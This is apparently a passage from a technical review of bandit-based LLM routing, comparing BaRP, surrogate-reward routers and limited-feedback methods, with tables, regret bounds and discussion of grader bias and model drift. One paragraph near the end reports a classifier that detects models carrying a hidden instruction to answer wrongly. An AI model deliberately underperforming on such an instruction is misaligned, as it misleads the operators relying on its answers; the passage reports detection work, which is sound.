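This training rule, REINFORCE, contains an importance weight because the gradient of $\log\pi(a)$ is the gradient of $\pi(a)$ divided by $\pi(a)$. The division corrects for how rarely the router picks some models. After training, the router stops exploring and always picks the model with the highest probability.

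#### Results

The data came from logs of every candidate model's result on each prompt, scored by exact match or rated by GPT-4. The candidates date from 2023, and the largest was GPT-4. The table compares average scores with those of RouterDC and GraphRouter, two routers trained on all the models' results.

| Task | GPT-4 always | RouterDC | GraphRouter | BaRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-C) | 96.2 | 92.0 | 94.2 | 96.6 |
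| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 65.9 | 59.7 | 66.3 | 64.6 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 81.2 | 61.0 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| Common sense (Winogrande) | 81.9 | 74.7 | 46.8 | 82.6 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 29.2 | 31.0 | 31.6 | 43.0 |
| Average | 70.9 | 63.7 | 65.4 | 73.6 |

Across the five tasks in the table and three unseen tasks, BaRP's average price per query was a seventh of GPT-4's and half of GraphRouter's. On the five tasks in the table, its quality advantage over GPT-4 comes entirely from Natural Questions. On the other four, BaRP averages 81.2 and GPT-4 averages 81.3. Using the best single model for each of those four tasks would give an average of 81.4. On the unseen tasks, BaRP beat GPT-4 only on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, by 46.3 to 40.9. Some other candidate may be better than GPT-4 at such questions, so the results don't show that the router can tell which prompts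 within a task need which model.

Wei and colleagues report that BaRP beats the two other routers by at least 12.46 per cent in relative terms, or 8 points. But both routers did worse than always using GPT-4, and GraphRouter did worse than the smallest model on Winogrande. Both had more information than BaRP, so the gap probably reflects how they were built or trained rather than a benefit of bandit feedback.

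The simulation also allowed more feedback per prompt than live use. BaRP trained for 100 passes over the logs and drew a model again for each prompt on every pass, so it could learn from the results of several models on the same prompt. In live use, each prompt normally gets one answer. This difference may explain why BaRP scored 0.743 in the paper's tests, while standard linear bandit methods scored at most 0.656. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to BaRP's ability to learn non-linear rules, but BaRP with a linear final layer scored 0.740.

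### Predicting the results of models that weren't called

Sending a query to one of 11 candidate models leaves the other ten results unobserved. In *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fill in some of these results with predictions. Using earlier data on all candidates, they train one small network to predict each model's reward on a prompt and another to predict how similarly the models will perform. After each query, the learner gets the chosen model's real reward and predicted rewards for several related models. It estimates each prediction's average bias, subtracts it, and trains on both the real and corrected rewards.

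If $K$ is the number of models, $d$ the number of features, $T$ the number of prompts and $g$ the number of predicted rewards per prompt, regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{dKT}{g+1}}+\varepsilon K\sqrt{\frac{T}{g+1}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual bound with $K/(g+1)$ models instead of $K$. With 11 models and four predictions per prompt, the learner explores as if there were 2.2 models, which more than halves this term. The second term grows with $\varepsilon$, the largest random error in a prediction.

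The bound assumes that, apart from a constant bias for each model, the predictions are right on average for every prompt. A trained network doesn't meet this assumption. If it overrates a model on legal questions, it will do so every time, so adding more legal questions won't average the error out. Sridhar and colleagues found errors of this kind in their own predictions.

A second learner, which uses only real rewards, guards against bad predictions. The system mixes the two learners' choices and gives more weight to whichever has done better, so its regret is close to that of the better one. The table shows the average reward on RouterBench, a public set of logs, at three levels of sensitivity to price. Thompson sampling draws a plausible set of weights at random for each prompt and picks the model that looks best under them. The last column shows a linear bandit method that is given every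 model's real result.

| Price sensitivity | Thompson sampling | BaRP | With predicted rewards | Every result observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.651 | 0.635 | 0.675 | 0.684 |
| Medium | 0.573 | 0.568 | 0.582 | 0.602 |
| High | 0.538 | 0.425 | 0.547 | 0.566 |

Predicted rewards helped in all nine combinations of dataset and price sensitivity, though the average improvement on one dataset was less than 1 per cent. BaRP did worse than Thompson sampling in seven of the nine combinations, whereas Wei and colleagues found that it did better.

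The new method had extra information in the comparison, because its predictors learned from earlier results of all candidates while Thompson sampling started with none. It is also unclear how much the correlations contribute. The printed formula puts the chance of using another model's predicted reward between 50 and 73 per cent whatever the correlation, with the lowest chance for the most similar models. Most of the benefit may come simply from having predictions.

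### Scoring only some of the answers

Both methods assume that every chosen answer gets a score. But users rarely rate answers, and having a person or another model rate them is expensive. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* studies a learner that can have only $m$ of $T$ answers scored. The learner picks models by upper confidence bounds, as Reid and colleagues' algorithm does. After every $T/m$ answers from a model, the learner has one of that model's past answers scored.

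It chooses the past prompt $x$ that most increases the determinant of $V$, a matrix that sums up the prompts already scored for that model. Because

$$\det(V+xx^\top)=\det(V)\,\big(1+x^\top V^{-1}x\big),$$

this is the prompt with the largest exploration bonus, the one on which the learner is least sure how the model performs. The organisation has to store old answers so that it can have them scored later.

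#### How much feedback more models require

Regret is at most of order $dT\sqrt{K/m}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the $m$ scores are spread evenly, each of the $K$ models gets $m/K$ of them. The error in predicting a model's reward shrinks as one over the square root of that number, so it is of order $d\sqrt{K/m}$ per prompt. Summing over $T$ prompts gives the bound. Quadrupling the feedback halves the bound if the set of models is fixed, and leaves it unchanged if the number of models also quadruples.

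The number of prompts doesn't affect the average regret per prompt, which falls only if the scoring budget grows. If the number of prompts doubles and the budget stays the same, total regret can double. When every answer gets a score, $m=T$ and the bound becomes $d\sqrt{KT}$, the usual bound for this kind of problem.

The experiments used six models, 40 features, and up to 60,000 prompts from Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 judged the answers of several models from 2023. The last column of the table gives the results when the learner gets scores for all six models' answers in each scored round.

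| Scored rounds | Chosen model's answers, best past prompt | Chosen model's answers, current prompt | All six models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,583 | 3,790 | 673 |
| 5,000 | 2,296 | 3,021 | 214 |
| 20,000 | 1,568 | 2,091 | 74 |

Looking back for an informative prompt reduces regret by 5 per cent with the smallest budget and 25 per cent with the largest. The bound is of little use at this scale because, with its missing constants set to 1, it exceeds the highest possible regret unless the learner has at least $d^2K=9{,}600$ scores. Twenty times as much feedback should reduce the bound by a factor of 4.5, but regret fell by a factor of only 2.3.

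Scoring all six answers to the same prompt works much better than scoring one answer to each of many prompts. A thousand rounds with all six answers scored take 6,000 scores and lead to a regret of 673, while 20,000 scores for single answers lead to a regret of 1,568. One reason is that a learner that sees all the results doesn't have to send real prompts to doubtful models to learn about them.

### When a person is one of the experts

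An organisation can obtain such comparisons for language models by sending old prompts to the other candidates, without giving any user a worse answer. In Wei and colleagues' data, the largest model cost about a third of a cent per query, so 10,000 old prompts would cost about 33 dollars, plus the cost of scoring. A person who spent two minutes on each prompt would need more than 330 hours to answer them all. Relying on bandit feedback is therefore partly a spending decision when the experts are models, but it is often unavoidable when they are people.

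The experts in these three routing studies are all language models. Adding a person as another candidate would require changes to the methods. BaRP treats all prices above the cap $\tau$ as equal. Suppose a person costs a dollar per answer and the largest model a third of a cent. If the cap is a third of a cent, the person appears no more expensive than the largest model. If the cap is a dollar, the price differences between models almost disappear, and the operator can no longer use the preference to choose between cheap and expensive models. A separate fee for the person would solve this.

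None of the three methods limits how many cases go to each expert. A provider can usually handle more queries but a person can't, so a router that sends cases to people would also need a queue like Lykouris and Weng's or a penalty that rises with use. Predicting a person's rewards would require a record of her past answers, which a new employee lacks. The router could keep the number of human answers low by learning the differences between models from repeated queries and saving the person's time for prompts on which the best model is uncertain.

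### Errors in automated grading

In all these studies, a language model supplied at least some of the scores. GPT-4 judged the answers in Nectar, including its own, and Sam and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Ding cites evidence that models favour their own outputs when judging.

Random grading errors make experts look closer in accuracy than they are. If a grader gets 10 per cent of its verdicts wrong for every model, a true accuracy gap of 6 points is measured as 4.8. The ranking stays the same, but with a deferral cost of 0.05, the rejector keeps cases that it should defer.

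A grader biased towards one model can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A is right on 80 per cent of prompts and model B on 76 per cent. The grader accepts all right answers, but also 10 per cent of A's wrong answers and 30 per cent of B's. A then appears to be right on 82 per cent of prompts and B on 83.2 per cent. A grader from another company may not help, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

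An organisation can correct the grader's scores by having people check a random sample of answers, say 200 from each model. For each model, the average difference between the grader's verdicts and theirs is the amount to subtract from its score. With many automated scores, the corrected gap between A and B has a standard error of about 2 points, compared with about 4 for an estimate from the 400 human verdicts alone. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes Meta-Router, a more general version of this idea that uses a few reliable labels to correct many biased comparisons.

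Moslem and Kelleher also describe a router that learns from users' behaviour and treats a repeated request as a sign of dissatisfaction. This signal takes no extra effort to collect, but it misses wrong answers that users believe.

### Models that change or disappear

A provider can replace the model behind an API without changing its name. This could have affected Ding's main data, because nobody recorded which versions of the models answered. In May 2026 he repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions, using only 48 questions. The larger model's answers were again more consistent than the smaller model's, but no more accurate.

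A router that scores few answers is slow to detect a change in a model. With 1,000 scores for 60,000 prompts, it scores one answer in 60, so the new version must give 3,000 answers before the router has 50 scores for it. Even then, the router averages those scores with the old version's. If the provider announces the change, the organisation can treat the new version as a new expert. Otherwise, it can test the model every day with a fixed set of questions to detect changes.

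The follow-up questions of Sam and colleagues can also help detect a change in the model. A classifier trained on the replies could tell models of different sizes apart. It also recognised models with a hidden instruction to answer wrongly, with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy on reading questions and 99 to 100 per cent on programming tasks. However, it learned from examples of both versions, which an organisation wouldn't have for an unannounced update. Detecting a change also doesn't show whether the model got better or worse, so the organisation would still need labelled cases.

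When a provider retires a model, the router can stop choosing it. Adding a new model is harder for BaRP because it has one output for each candidate and would need further training. UniRoute, another router that Moslem and Kelleher describe, avoids this further training. It sorts prompts into groups by their embeddings and records each model's error rate in each group. It then sends a new prompt to the model with the lowest price-adjusted error rate in that prompt's group. To add a model, the organisation only has to run it on a stored set of test prompts and score the answers.

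### Answers without a single correct label

Many requests, such as those for a summary or a piece of code, have several good answers, which makes agreement hard to measure. In Sam and colleagues' programming test, agreement had an AUROC of 0.5000 for GPT-4o-mini, as it would if no two programs matched and every case got the same score. Grouping answers by meaning helps, but a model may still give ten different answers that are all good. Ding's results cover only multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so they don't show how well agreement works for open-ended requests.

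Exact matching creates a similar problem for routers. GPT-4 scored only 29 per cent on Natural Questions, the benchmark where BaRP outperformed it by the most. If those scores come from exact matches, BaRP may have learned partly to pick models that word their answers like the answer key, rather than models that are correct more often.

The optimal rule also works with a score between 0 and 1, as long as the score reflects how much better one answer is than another. Comparisons are often easier to collect than scores, and Moslem and Kelleher describe several routers that learn from them. But a comparison shows only which answer someone preferred. If users prefer the expensive model's answer 90 per cent of the time, those answers may be much better or only slightly better, and the router can't determine whether they are worth the price without the size of the difference.
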